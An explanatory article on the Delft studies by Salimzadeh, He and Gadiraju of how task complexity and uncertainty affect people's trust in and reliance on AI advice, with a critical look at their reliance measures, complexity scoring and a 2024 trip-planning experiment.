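# Task complexity and uncertainty in human-AI decisions: the studies of Sara Salimzadeh, Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju

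## The research programme and how it measures trust and reliance

In human-AI decision-making, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Such systems estimate for judges whether a defendant will reoffend, suggest diagnoses to doctors and score the risk of loan applicants for banks. Some of the advice is wrong, so the person has to work out when to follow it. Most research on how people do this has concentrated on the person (experience, cognitive biases, knowledge of AI) or on the AI system (its accuracy, its explanations). Sara Salimzadeh, Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju, computer scientists at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, have instead concentrated on the task.

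Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju are concerned that a finding about AI advice on one task may not hold for another. In her doctoral thesis, *Living in the Age of AI*, Salimzadeh (2024) points out that trust in a tool that predicts reoffending is hard to compare with trust in one that recommends films, because researchers have no standard way to describe how the two tasks differ. Earlier experiments that she reviews have conflicting results. In two of them, one on spotting defective objects and one on estimating apartment prices, people working with an AI system did worse when the task had more features to consider. In a third, participants looked for a suitable house under either three or five constraints, and the extra constraints made no significant difference, apparently because people learned as they went.

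The group's first paper, *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, appeared in June 2023. It reviews the tasks used in earlier studies and scores their complexity by the number of pieces of information, the number of steps and how much either changes during the task. In May 2024 the same three researchers published *Dealing with Uncertainty*, an experiment in which individuals planned trips with AI advice. In July 2024 Salimzadeh and Gadiraju published *When in Doubt!*, which gave similar tasks to people working together, and a short paper on DecisionTime, the software framework used in both experiments. Salimzadeh defended her thesis, which collects all four papers, on 3 December 2024. Arie van Deursen was her promotor (the professor formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate) and Gadiraju her co-promotor. AI for Fintech Research, a collaboration between the bank ING and the university, funded the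 work. Experiments on tasks with several steps followed in 2025, too late to be included in the thesis.

### Trust, reliance and the properties of a task

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour in response to the system's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A client may follow a distrusted adviser's recommendation because nothing better is on offer, or turn down a particular recommendation despite trusting the adviser in general.

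Trust and reliance can also diverge in experimental data. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and received AI advice either on its own or with the most influential words highlighted. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Yet among people whose first answer was wrong, the share who followed correct advice was about 30% without highlighting and 39% with it. This difference is at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05), so it is not strong evidence about highlighting, but it shows why researchers cannot use a trust questionnaire in place of a record of people's decisions.

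The Delft experiments collect data on both trust and reliance. Salimzadeh assessed trust with an established questionnaire, Trust in Automation, in which people rate such things as the system's reliability, its predictability and the intentions of its developers on a five-point scale. She computed measures of reliance from participants' decisions.

Task complexity, difficulty and uncertainty are also distinct. Task complexity is how much information and how many steps a task involves, whoever performs it. Comparing phone contracts on twelve terms is more complex than comparing them on four. Task difficulty depends on the person. A native speaker may finish a crossword in minutes while someone learning the language gives up on the same one. Task uncertainty is how unpredictable the outcome is because information is incomplete or unreliable. Packing for a walk in two weeks' time involves much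 more uncertainty than packing for one this afternoon, even if the list of things to consider is identical. In the Delft work, this becomes a contrast between diagnostic tasks, about the present, and prognostic tasks, about the future. Salimzadeh accepts that uncertainty can make a task more complex, but treats the two as separate dimensions that an experimenter can vary independently.

### Why participants decide twice

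A participant whose final answer matches the AI advice may have adopted the advice or may have had the same answer in mind all along. To tell these cases apart, researchers ask participants to decide once without help and again after seeing the advice. The procedure comes from older research on advice between people, where it is called the judge-advisor system.

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) had 249 people answer logic questions, each with four possible answers. Participants first saw only the question and chose an answer. A second page showed the question again with their choice and the AI system's, and let them change their answer. The AI system was right on four of every six questions (66.7%), an accuracy Salimzadeh later also used for trip planning. Advice at that level is useful but unsafe to follow blindly. People who overestimated their own performance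 relied on the AI system significantly less than people who judged themselves accurately. The researchers could detect this only because they knew what each person had thought beforehand.

However, this procedure may itself reduce over-reliance (following wrong advice). Gaole He and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues on ways to make people think before accepting AI advice, one of which is to ask for a first decision before showing the advice. Buçinca's team found that such methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. A two-stage experiment therefore probably understates how often people would follow wrong advice in products that show it immediately.

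### The measures

The Delft group computes five measures of reliance from the two decisions:

- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI advice ÷ all decisions.
- Switch fraction = decisions changed to match the AI advice ÷ decisions that first differed from it.
- Accuracy with initial disagreement = correct final decisions among those that first differed from the AI advice ÷ decisions that first differed from it.
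- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person began wrong, the AI was right and the person adopted its advice ÷ all cases in which the person began wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person began right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person began right and the AI was wrong.

For the agreement and switch fractions, Salimzadeh cites Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) and Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020). RAIR and RSR come from *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), and Schemmer and colleagues gave them their present form in 2023. *Knowing About Knowing* includes a formula for accuracy with initial disagreement, but its printed numerator mistakenly counts all correct final decisions, including those where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The printed formula could therefore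 produce an accuracy above 100%. The version above counts only correct final decisions that followed an initial disagreement, as the measure's name requires.

RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the person and the AI began with the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person changes it, they have followed neither, and it is doubtful that "reliance" is the right word.

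When a task has two possible answers, accuracy with initial disagreement is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by the number of cases used to calculate each. With more than two answers, it also includes cases where the person and the AI initially gave different wrong answers.

### Three trips

For example, a person might plan three trips, each with one best route. The AI system picks the best route for the first and second trips and a bad one for the third. Before seeing any advice, the person picks the best route for the first and third trips but not the second. The person and the AI therefore initially agree on the first trip and disagree on the other two.

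If the person switches only when the AI is right, they change their answer on the second trip and keep their first answer on the third. All three final answers are correct, and two of them match the advice. If the person always switches, they get the second trip right but the third wrong. The table also includes a person with the same first answers who never switches.

| Measure | Switches only when the AI is right | Always switches | Never switches |
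|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 2/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Switch fraction | 1/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Accuracy over all trips | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| RAIR | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| RSR | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 |

A person who always switches to the AI's advice has full agreement and a perfect RAIR of 1, but an RSR of 0. Agreement and RAIR alone could make this look like ideal cooperation. The two accuracy measures show a problem, but they give the same values for a person who always switches and one who never does. The agreement and switch fractions distinguish these two people but do not take into account whether the advice was right. RAIR and RSR together show that the first person abandons right answers and the second rejects corrections. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how bias in an AI system affects reliance,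 reports the pair as two dimensions, each with an ideal value of 1.

The example also illustrates complementary performance, in which a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. The team's accuracy must exceed max(P_H, P_AI), where P_H is the person's accuracy without advice and P_AI is the AI's accuracy. Here both are 2/3, so only the person who switches selectively achieves this. Real participants seldom do. In the hotel-review experiment, the researchers had selected reviews on which the AI was right half the time. People alone were right on about 55% of them, and advice did not significantly improve their accuracy.

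The 2024 trip-planning experiment gave each participant three trips, with wrong advice on one. A participant's RSR therefore depends on a single decision. It can only be 0 or 1, and it cannot be computed for anyone whose initial decision on that trip was wrong. Averages over many participants can still be informative, but individual scores carry very little information.

### No agreed standard

Researchers do not agree on these measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, broadly the ability to follow AI advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. They found three competing views of what the term covers. Ten experiments took the "traditional" view, which compares the person's final decision with the advice and ignores their first answer. Another ten used RAIR and RSR. The remaining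 two took a "dominance" view, which concerns whether the technology's influence on the person does good or harm.

These definitions can classify the same act differently. On the second trip above, the person starts wrong, gets correct advice and takes it. This is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance under RAIR, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. The first trip, where the person and the AI agreed throughout, counts as appropriate reliance in the traditional view but is not counted in RAIR or RSR. The denominator for over-reliance also varies. Raees and Papangelis divide the number of right answers that people abandon for wrong advice by all initial disagreements, which gives 1/2 for the person who always switches. Dividing instead by the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, as RSR does, gives 1/1.

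The review also shows how widely other researchers use the Delft group's measures. Overall accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, and 13 reported some form of over-reliance. Ten reported RAIR and five reported accuracy with initial disagreement. According to the review's list of the measures used in each study, Gadiraju co-authored half the studies that report RAIR, four of the five that report accuracy with initial disagreement, and all five that use the Trust in Automation questionnaire. The Delft results are therefore much easier to compare with one another than with the rest of the field.

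Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical foundation and can lead to contradictions. If a person cannot tell good advice from bad, and the AI system is right more often than they are, their best policy is to follow the advice every time, as Schemmer and colleagues also accept for purely random errors. Yet that policy gives an RSR of 0. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability of following the advice, and use a perfectly rational decision-maker facing the same task as the benchmark. They split a person's losses into two parts, one from relying too much or too little and one from failing to tell the cases apart. This distinction matters for any study of uncertainty, because a task that offers only estimates may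 not contain the information a person would need to catch the AI's mistakes. A low RSR on such a task could reflect either careless deference or a sensible response to missing information.

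## The 2023 review: scoring the complexity of tasks in earlier studies

Before running their own experiments, the Delft researchers examined the tasks used in earlier studies of human-AI decision-making. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) asked whether those studies had taken task complexity into account, and whether a complexity score would make the studies easier to compare. They had noticed that researchers often gave weak reasons for their choice of task. For example, one team had picked a subject because it had plenty of datasets, and another had reused a task from previous studies.

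The review covers papers published from January 2019 to August 2022 in eight conferences and journals on human-computer interaction. A search for seven phrases, such as "AI-assisted decision making", returned 5,037 results. The group kept full papers in which people made decisions with an AI system's help and the researchers analysed the results quantitatively. They dropped papers that contained only interviews or surveys, along with studies of debugging, sketching and other creative work, which left 127 papers.

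### Wood's three dimensions

The scoring system adapts a theory of tasks that Robert Wood published in 1986. Wood, in *Task complexity*, divides every task into products, acts and information cues: what a person has to produce, what they have to do, and what information they use. Wood derives three dimensions of complexity from these, which Salimzadeh and colleagues measure as follows:

- Component complexity is the number of distinct information cues.
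- Coordinative complexity is the number of steps.
- Dynamic complexity is the number of cues or steps that can vary while the person is deciding.

In Wood's theory, the overall complexity of a task is a weighted sum:

TC_overall = α · TC_component + β · TC_coordinative + γ · TC_dynamic

The Delft group did not use this sum, because it is unclear how the three dimensions relate to one another. The choice of weights can decide which of two tasks is more complex. Suppose one task has 12 cues and 2 steps, and another 4 cues and 10 steps. Their totals are 26 and 18 if cues count double, but 16 and 24 if steps do. The group therefore reports three separate numbers for each task, in the order (component, coordinative, dynamic).

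Their main example is a task in which a person predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The defendant's profile has seven cues: race, gender, age, number of prior offences, the name of the charge, its degree, and days in custody. The AI system's prediction is the eighth. The person makes an initial decision, reviews the prediction and makes a final decision, which is three steps. Nothing changes during the task, so the score is (8, 3, 0).

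### How explanations raise the score

Under the Delft rules, explanations make a task more complex because the person has to take them in as well, even though they are supposed to make AI advice easier to understand. Highlighting the most important features adds one cue. Showing the top features with their numerical weights adds two, as does a counterfactual explanation, which shows which facts would have to change, and to what, for the AI system to give the opposite answer. A confidence score and a statement of the system's accuracy each add one cue.

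The group applied these rules to a reoffending study with 30 trials and seven versions of the display. The plain version had 12 cues, and the one with counterfactual explanations had 14. When a study had several versions, the group scored only the one that tested the researchers' main idea, which was usually the most complex. The review's averages therefore describe the more demanding versions of these tasks.

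Adjustable explanations let a person alter the facts of a case and watch the prediction change, which also shows how the facts work in combination. The Delft group therefore uses a separate rule for them, counting every possible combination of features as a cue. Two features give three cues, one for each feature alone and one for the relationship between them. For n features there are 2^n − 1 cues, the number of ways to choose at least one feature. Dynamic complexity is this maximum minus the n features the person starts with, or 2^n − 1 − n. For seven features that is 128 − 1 − 7 = 120, so the adjustable version of the reoffending task scores (12, 30, 120).

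This rule counts what a person could examine, which may be far more than anyone does examine. A task gets the same score whether someone tries three changes or a hundred. The score also grows quickly with the number of features, reaching 1,013 for ten. One medical image search tool in the review has a dynamic complexity of 1,023, which is 2^10 − 1. If that score came from the same formula, it is too high by ten, the number of features that should have been subtracted. The scale is hard to interpret because it also covers studies in which dynamic complexity comes from letting people choose whether to see the AI advice, which makes only one step per decision optional.

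### What the review found

The average task had a component complexity of 6.9. Salimzadeh and colleagues classed tasks with fewer than 5 cues as low (33.7%), those with 5 to 9 as medium (40%) and those with more than 9 as high (26.2%). In the task with the fewest cues, just one, people watched a video clip and judged whether someone's attention had drifted.

The average leaves out the tasks with the most cues. The paper gives the range as 1 to 23 cues and treats a further 12% of tasks, with 24 to 132 cues, as outliers. The standard deviation could not be as low as the reported 4.3 if these were included. Including them would raise the mean to about 9 or more, at the top of the medium band.

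Coordinative complexity averaged 25.1 steps (standard deviation 25.9), again apparently excluding outliers. The highest score was 420, for 210 questions about quality control in a drinking-glass factory.

Dynamic complexity was rare, although the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. It reports that 95% of tasks scored between 0 and 2, but 10 of its 36 example scores are higher than 2, and those 10 alone are about 8% of the 127 tasks. The group also says it based the cut-offs for dynamic complexity on quartiles, with 4 or more as "high", but the top quarter cannot begin at 4 if 95% of tasks score 2 or less.

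The example scores show how much tasks with the same name can differ:

| Task | Cues | Steps | Dynamic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis, study A | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Medical diagnosis, study B | 6 | 240 | 0 |
| Predicting reoffending | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Predicting reoffending and loan default | 132 | 10 | 0 |
| Film recommendation, study A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Film recommendation, study B | 28 | 1 | 0 |

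The score is useful because it shows whether participants looked at 2 pieces of information or 28, which a reader cannot tell from a description such as "film recommendation".

Equal scores are less informative. The group found a child-welfare task and a nutrition task with the same component complexity, although only the child-welfare task had high stakes and needed extensive expertise. They concluded that low-complexity tasks are alike enough for findings to carry over between them, since more than 93% of these tasks had low stakes and needed no special knowledge. That conclusion requires studies with similar scores to have had similar results, but the review compares only the tasks, not the results.

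Most studies (67.7%) did not state the stakes of their tasks. The group judged the missing stakes itself, and classed 39.7% of tasks as high-stakes, 54.8% as low-stakes and 5.4% as including both. One study in the last category asked people to approve or reject requests to run software on company computers. In the high-stakes version, a hacker was targeting the company, while in the low-stakes version, participants were told they would be invited to a party if they did well.

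### Three studies that considered complexity

Only three of the 127 papers had considered complexity when designing the task, and their results conflict. Extra complexity hurt performance in the study of defective objects by Bansal and colleagues (2019) and the study of apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021). In the apartment-price study, people had to predict an AI system's output, and they struggled to detect its errors when more features were on display. Salimzadeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Extra complexity did not hurt performance in the house-hunting study by Tolmeijer and colleagues (2021), a team that included Gadiraju, apparently because of practice.

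These findings conflict on whether complexity hurts performance, but the studies measured different things. The apartment-price result comes from a task in which people predicted an AI system's output rather than made decisions with its help. The Delft group calls this a proxy task, and cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which results from proxy tasks failed to predict results from actual decisions. The apartment-price result may therefore be weak evidence of how people use advice. The researchers also added complexity in different ways, with Bansal's team adding features to look at and Tolmeijer's adding constraints for a house to satisfy.

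If practice explains Tolmeijer's result, the effect of extra information should depend on how many rounds people complete, because more rounds would give them more chance to adapt. In the Delft scoring, though, more rounds make a task more complex.

### Does the score measure complexity?

The rules count each trial as at least one step. The group evidently counted both stages of two-stage trials, which is how 210 factory questions became 420 steps. Most of the variation in coordinative complexity therefore comes from the length of the experiment. The two medical diagnosis tasks in the table each have six cues, yet one is in the lowest band for steps and the other is far into the highest. Judging 240 cases takes a doctor longer than judging a few, but it doesn't make any single case harder to work out.

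Salimzadeh and colleagues cite fatigue as one reason for their interest in the number of trials, and they recommend spreading long experiments over several sessions. But fatigue is a state of the person, whereas the group defines complexity as a property of the task.

Their step count is also narrower than Wood's idea as other researchers understand it. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) describes coordinative complexity as the relationships and dependencies between parts of a task. Planning a wedding is complex in this sense, because the date limits the choice of venue and the venue limits the guest list. Thirty unrelated predictions about defendants may involve many steps, but they have no such dependencies.

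Counting cues also has weaknesses. The group treated tables, paragraphs, photographs and complicated plots alike because it had no basis for estimating how much work each takes to read. A video of a person's face can therefore count as one cue, while a row of seven simple facts counts as seven. Stakes do not affect the score either, because the group could not translate risk into cues or steps.

Missing information is especially hard to score. The group accepts that a task becomes harder and more error-prone when a necessary fact is absent, but has no way to identify which facts each task needs. Deleting three facts from the defendant's profile would lower component complexity from 8 to 5, even if it made a sound decision impossible. Uncertainty therefore needs a separate measure, which the group provided in the 2024 trip-planning experiment.

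The cut-offs for component complexity, which that experiment also uses, come from psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. The Delft group takes from it that an average person can hold between five and nine objects in short-term memory. But participants in these studies seldom have to remember the cues, which usually stay on the screen. They can compare two cues, reach a partial conclusion and go back for a third. Miller's limit doesn't imply that a tenth visible cue makes a decision suddenly harder, so "low", "medium" and "high" are best read as convenient labels.

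In *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, Beckmann and Goode (2017) define complexity as the number of cues a person has to process in parallel, a count that fits a memory limit better. Twelve facts that someone can check one at a time would then be simpler than four facts that make sense only together. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* also includes what the person already knows, since an expert may see a single pattern where a beginner sees six separate facts. This definition probably comes closer to the mental effort involved, but it gives up what the Delft group wanted most, a score that stays the same whoever performs the task.

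### Reliability and acknowledged limits

The group acknowledges that the scores depend on judgement, because two people could disagree about what counts as a cue or a step. The three authors discussed the rules repeatedly and went through 30 papers before settling on a final version. Neither the paper nor the version in Salimzadeh's thesis reports how often independent coders gave the same task the same score, so readers cannot know whether a difference between 8 and 10 cues comes from the tasks or the coders.

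The review also reports the share of proxy tasks inconsistently, as 14% in the results section and 25% in the discussion, which would be about 18 or 32 of the 127 papers. The thesis repeats both figures. The conclusion that most researchers used actual decisions holds either way, but the problem with proxy tasks would be nearly twice as common at the higher figure.

Other researchers can check the coding, because the group put its annotations online with the paper. Salimzadeh (2024) also released them under an open licence as a dataset, *The Annotation of the Complexity and Diverse Features of Decision Tasks*. The dataset records each task's complexity, domain, type and required expertise.

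Salimzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that they searched only human-computer interaction venues over about four years and may have missed relevant work elsewhere. They do not claim to have fully explained why researchers neglect complexity. They say the framework needs extending to cover stakes, ways of displaying information and other task characteristics.

### Later use of the scoring

Later researchers have mostly adapted Wood's dimensions again, without adopting the Delft rules in full. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, cite the review as an example of how to standardise tasks. They gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard and three tasks with increasing numbers of cues and acts. The chatbot reduced mental workload overall and saved time on the less demanding tasks, but both advantages shrank as complexity rose.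 These counts can therefore be informative when researchers vary them within one setting. The review had the larger and harder aim of comparing tasks across settings, such as a factory task with a medical one.

A related exploratory study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), combines cues and steps into a single total, which the Delft group avoided doing. Two of its tasks score 3 and the other two score 9. The study leaves out dynamic complexity because nothing changed during the tasks.

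The Delft group had hoped to build a tool that would score complexity automatically. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) have built one with different rules, described in *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*. Their tool combines Wood's dimensions with three other frameworks and caps the number of acts at ten, so a long list of trials cannot raise the score indefinitely. It also grades coordination by how much the parts of a task depend on one another.

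Doleh and colleagues validated their tool on 4,238 scenarios written by AI models. On 44 of these, five AI models acting as judges agreed almost perfectly about complexity (an intraclass correlation of 0.997, where 1 is complete agreement). The 2023 review lacks this sort of check, but agreement between AI models does not show that people find the high-scoring scenarios harder, and Doleh and colleagues leave testing that to future work. The tool's scores also had a correlation of 0.91 with the number of words in a scenario, so they could largely reflect length.

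Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, start from much the same problem as the Delft group. They blame poor task descriptions for contradictory findings about AI explanations. They therefore classify studies by who is analysing the data, why, and what the data are, with separate entries for expertise in the subject, in data analysis and in AI. This captures some of the differences between the child-welfare and nutrition tasks, but it does not produce a numerical score.

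Researchers studying reliance have continued to neglect the task. Raees and Papangelis observe that studies of appropriate reliance often leave out task difficulty, and they call for more work on complexity.

Research from July 2026 suggests that it also matters whether a task has right and wrong answers, which none of Wood's dimensions covers. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extends an earlier image study by the same researchers, apparently one that the Delft group had scored as (4, 90, 0). In the new version, people corrected the boxes that an AI system drew around objects in pictures, a task with right and wrong answers. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who did not. The negative effect disappeared in two further experiments, where people chose the words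 that best indicated the topic of a text, which is partly a matter of opinion.

Participants also thought the system was getting worse in the image task and better in the text tasks, although its accuracy never changed. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, which counting cues and steps would not measure. But images and texts differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not show that subjectivity was the cause.

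## The 2024 experiment with individuals: exact information against forecasts

In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) studied uncertainty, which the 2023 scores leave out. They asked 258 people to plan trips with an AI system's help, and varied the number of constraints on each trip and how precisely people knew those constraints.

### The trip-planning task

Participants had to find the route that kept both travel time and cost as low as possible. They studied a map and information about the routes, then chose a route. They then saw the AI system's recommendation, with visual and written explanations, and made a final choice.

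Participants had to consider 4 constraints (low complexity), 8 (medium) or 12 (high). At each level, half did a diagnostic task, planning trips for the present moment with an exact value for every constraint. The other half did a prognostic task, planning trips two weeks ahead with ranges, estimates and probabilities, such as a low chance of rain or a high likelihood of rush-hour traffic. This gave six groups of about 43 people. Each person planned three trips, and the AI recommended a wrong route for one trip, chosen at random.

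The group built the task with DecisionTime, its software for route-planning experiments. It generates maps from OpenStreetMap data, and a web server passes them to an interface that records what people do. By default, researchers prepare the AI suggestions in advance, so they can set how often the advice is wrong. The interface and the full list of trips are publicly available in *Code underlying the publication* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024).

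Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They received £8 an hour plus 20p for each correct answer. Before starting, they practised on a sample trip and took a quiz about the constraints. The researchers recruited 285 people and excluded 27 who failed the quiz or an attention check.

### Predictions and results

The group predicted that people would rely on the AI less appropriately when tasks were more complex or more uncertain. Salimzadeh counts both predictions as partly supported. The group also predicted that complexity and uncertainty would each increase trust, but found no evidence of either effect. Finally, it predicted that appropriate reliance would be low when complexity and uncertainty were both high. Salimzadeh rejects this hypothesis because of what she calls a "turning point", discussed below.

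The table shows the average for each level of complexity across both kinds of task, and for each kind of task across all levels of complexity.

| Measure | Low (4) | Medium (8) | High (12) | Diagnostic | Prognostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Switch fraction | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
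| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| RAIR | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| RSR | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Complexity significantly affected every measure except the agreement fraction, and uncertainty significantly affected every measure except RSR. Most of the drop in accuracy came between 4 and 8 constraints. Going from 8 to 12 significantly changed only the switch fraction.

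Participants' average accuracy was higher than the AI's 0.67 in low-complexity tasks and in diagnostic tasks, but lower in the other three columns. In those three, people would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation, including the wrong one.

### Did people rely on the AI more?

Salimzadeh and her colleagues conclude that people relied more on the AI when the task was uncertain. The switch fraction supports this, rising from 0.22 to 0.31, but the agreement fraction fell from 0.60 to 0.54, meaning that people's final choices matched the advice less often.

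Both can happen because people's first choices changed too. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, use the term "match rate" for how often a person's first choice matches the AI's. A high match rate produces high agreement even if people rarely change their minds.

Salimzadeh does not report the match rate, but it can be estimated from the other two figures by assuming that people who began in agreement with the AI kept their answer. Out of 100 diagnostic decisions, about 49 would have matched the advice from the start, and people would have switched on 11 of the other 51, bringing final agreement to 60. Out of 100 prognostic decisions, only about 33 would have matched at first, and people would have switched on 21 of the other 67, bringing final agreement to 54. The advice therefore changed nearly twice as many decisions in prognostic tasks, but final agreement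 was lower because fewer decisions had matched the advice at first.

The fall in agreement is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.01 suggests. A t-test on the published averages and standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size, gives about 0.05. Salimzadeh's test compares ranks rather than averages, so the two p-values can differ, but the difference in agreement is small by either method.

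### No measurable change in trust

Neither complexity nor uncertainty had a significant effect on trust. Salimzadeh allowed for differences in people's confidence with numbers, affinity for technology, familiarity with such systems and general tendency to trust them. She concludes that trust is "orthogonal" (unrelated) to complexity and uncertainty.

That goes further than the evidence supports. The group chose its sample size to have a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Participants also rated the system after seeing only one kind of task, so they couldn't compare that task with an easier or harder one.

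The result supports measuring trust and reliance separately. In an experiment with 298 people, Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two (r = 0.25), whether they measured reliance by agreement or by switching.

### How RAIR and RSR treat people with no eligible cases

Just as people who began wrong on the trip with bad advice have no RSR, those who began right on both trips with good advice have no RAIR. Salimzadeh does not explain how she scored these people, but her averages suggest that she gave them 0.

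In diagnostic tasks, accuracy was 0.72 and agreement with the AI was 0.60, a gap of 0.12 averaged over three trips. If each trip has one best route, a final choice on either of the two trips with good advice is right exactly when it matches the AI's, so those trips add the same amount to accuracy and to agreement. The whole gap must then come from the trip with bad advice, where the share of people who chose the best route was about 36 percentage points (3 × 0.12) higher than the share who followed the AI.

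RSR in diagnostic tasks was 0.50. If this average covers only people who began right, half of them kept their answer and half gave it up, presumably for the AI's, so the two halves cancel out. The 36 points would then have to come from people who began wrong, received wrong advice and still ended up right, which is hard to believe of more than a third of participants. If people with no eligible case scored 0, an RSR of 0.50 means only that half of all participants began right on that trip and kept their answer, which fits the other figures. The same check supports this second reading in every other column.

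Scoring them as 0 would also explain why RAIR and RSR add up to less than 1 throughout the table. A person who switched at random would have an expected total of 1. Taken literally, the published averages would mean that participants were worse than chance at telling good advice from bad.

If this inference is right, both measures partly reflect how well people did without help. The fall in RSR from 0.64 at low complexity to 0.34 at medium complexity would be partly due to fewer people finding the best route by themselves. The rise in RAIR with complexity would be partly due to more people starting with a wrong answer that the AI could correct. Salimzadeh interprets the low RAIR of 0.22 in simple tasks as under-reliance, but many of those participants may have needed no correction.

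### The turning point

Accuracy with initial disagreement depended on the combination of complexity and uncertainty. In diagnostic tasks, it fell steadily as the number of constraints rose. In prognostic tasks, it fell between 4 and 8 constraints, then rose at 12, where it was higher than in diagnostic tasks of the same complexity. Overall accuracy in prognostic tasks was also highest at 12 constraints, where it came close to the AI's.

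Salimzadeh interprets this as a turning point after which people rely on the AI more appropriately. She suggests that people overestimate their own ability on moderately complex tasks but are more willing to accept help when a task is clearly beyond them.

However, accuracy can rise without any improvement in people's ability to recognise bad advice. Suppose someone's first choice is wrong on all three trips and never matches the AI's. If they accept all of the AI's advice instead of ignoring it, they get two trips right instead of none, and their accuracy with initial disagreement rises from 0 to 0.67. On this measure, blanket deference to the AI would therefore look like more appropriate reliance. This alternative explanation is an inference from the design, and Salimzadeh does not test it.

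The published figures rule out the extreme form of this explanation, in which people in the prognostic group always switched to the AI's advice. The average switch fraction in high-complexity tasks was 0.34, so the prognostic group's average could not have been much above 0.68 even if nobody in the diagnostic group had ever switched. But people in the prognostic group may have deferred more often than at medium complexity without choosing any better when to do so. Salimzadeh gives a similar explanation, suggesting that they gave up some control and relied heavily on the AI.

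She observed that in the more complex tasks, people tended to make their final choice within about twenty seconds of seeing the advice. They did so without carefully rechecking the information or exploring other routes, which looks like deference. But people clicked on the route controls significantly more in prognostic tasks than in diagnostic ones, which suggests that they were putting effort into the decision.

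RAIR and RSR for each group, calculated only from people with eligible cases, could help decide between the two explanations. If people deferred more, RAIR would be higher and RSR lower at 12 constraints than at 8, whereas better judgement of the advice could raise RAIR without lowering RSR. Salimzadeh plots accuracy and accuracy with initial disagreement for all six groups, but gives RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction only as the broader averages in the table above. Other researchers could calculate the missing figures, because Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) have released participants' behaviour data as *Data underlying the publication*.

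Even then, with about 43 people in the group and one piece of bad advice each, RSR would depend on only about 43 decisions at most, and fewer after excluding people whose initial decision was wrong.

The trips could also explain the turning point. The researchers wrote 24 trips, four for each of the six groups (apparently one for practice and three for the experiment), so people in different groups planned different trips. If the three trips with 12 uncertain constraints happened to have a more obvious best route, or an AI mistake that was easier to spot, accuracy would rise for reasons unrelated to complexity or uncertainty. Using several interchangeable sets of trips for each group would have made this less likely.

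### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

Complexity and uncertainty were partly linked. Some constraints, such as weather and traffic, change over time. Low-complexity trips had equal numbers of changeable and fixed constraints, but the group deliberately gave the more complex trips a larger share of changeable ones. In prognostic tasks, going from 4 constraints to 12 therefore added information and made a larger share of it uncertain. This matters less in diagnostic tasks, where people had exact values for everything.

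The AI was 66.7% accurate in every group, so differences between groups cannot come from better or worse advice. But this also made the advice more valuable as the task became harder. People's own choices presumably got worse with more constraints or vaguer information, while the AI stayed as accurate, so switching more often was sensible. In practice, an AI system would probably also make more mistakes about a trip in two weeks than about one today.

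Each person received only one wrong recommendation, so the experiment cannot show whether people learn to recognise the AI's mistakes. But it resembles occasional use of a travel planner, where people see few errors and have little chance to learn from them.

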